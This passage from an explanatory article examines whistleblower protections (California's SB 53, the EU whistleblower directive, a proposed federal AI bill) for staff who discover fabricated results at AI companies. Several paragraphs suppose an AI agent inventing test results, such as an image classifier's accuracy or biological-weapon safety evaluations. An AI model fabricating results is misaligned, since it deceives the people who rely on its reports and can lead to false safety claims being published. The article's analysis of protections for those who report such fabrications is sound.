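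But if the head of the laboratory learns that the number is false and publishes it anyway, a junior researcher who objects is in much the same position as Perez. The same is true at an AI company if a manager wants to release a model based on test results that an agent invented.

Outside investigators have a milder version of this problem. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but writes that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies. It says that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

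### What protects staff at AI companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids companies that develop the most powerful AI models from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law itself. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A danger counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

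The law would not normally protect someone who reports that an agent made up the accuracy of an image classifier. It might protect a safety researcher who reports that the company published made-up results from a test of whether its model could help make a biological weapon, because SB 53 also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risks. It might not protect an engineer without a safety role who reports the same thing.

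The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, so it now protects many people at AI companies who report such breaches. But the Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, so a false result in an ordinary paper would rarely count as a breach.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* also raises the question of whether the directive protects people who delegate reporting to an agent. For instance, an engineer might set up a system that automatically sends suspicious logs to a regulator. She would be responsible for the report without having read it, and it is unclear who would be liable if it were wrong.

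Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. It would protect employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities in AI systems or dangers to public safety. Like SB 53, it is about danger rather than false science.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) gives some idea of what staff risk by reporting. It examined a random sample of whistleblowers from public lists of notable cases in various industries. Reporting harmed the career prospects of 43% to 57% of them. Notable cases probably involve more conflict than ordinary ones, so this range may be too high for a typical engineer. Only 13% reported anonymously, and the whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent, external bodies as their cases went on.

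The study discusses a central office that would receive and investigate tips about AI companies and offer whistleblowers money or protection. This could help an engineer who finds fabricated safety results and doesn't know whether any of these laws cover her, given her job title, her location and the size of the danger.
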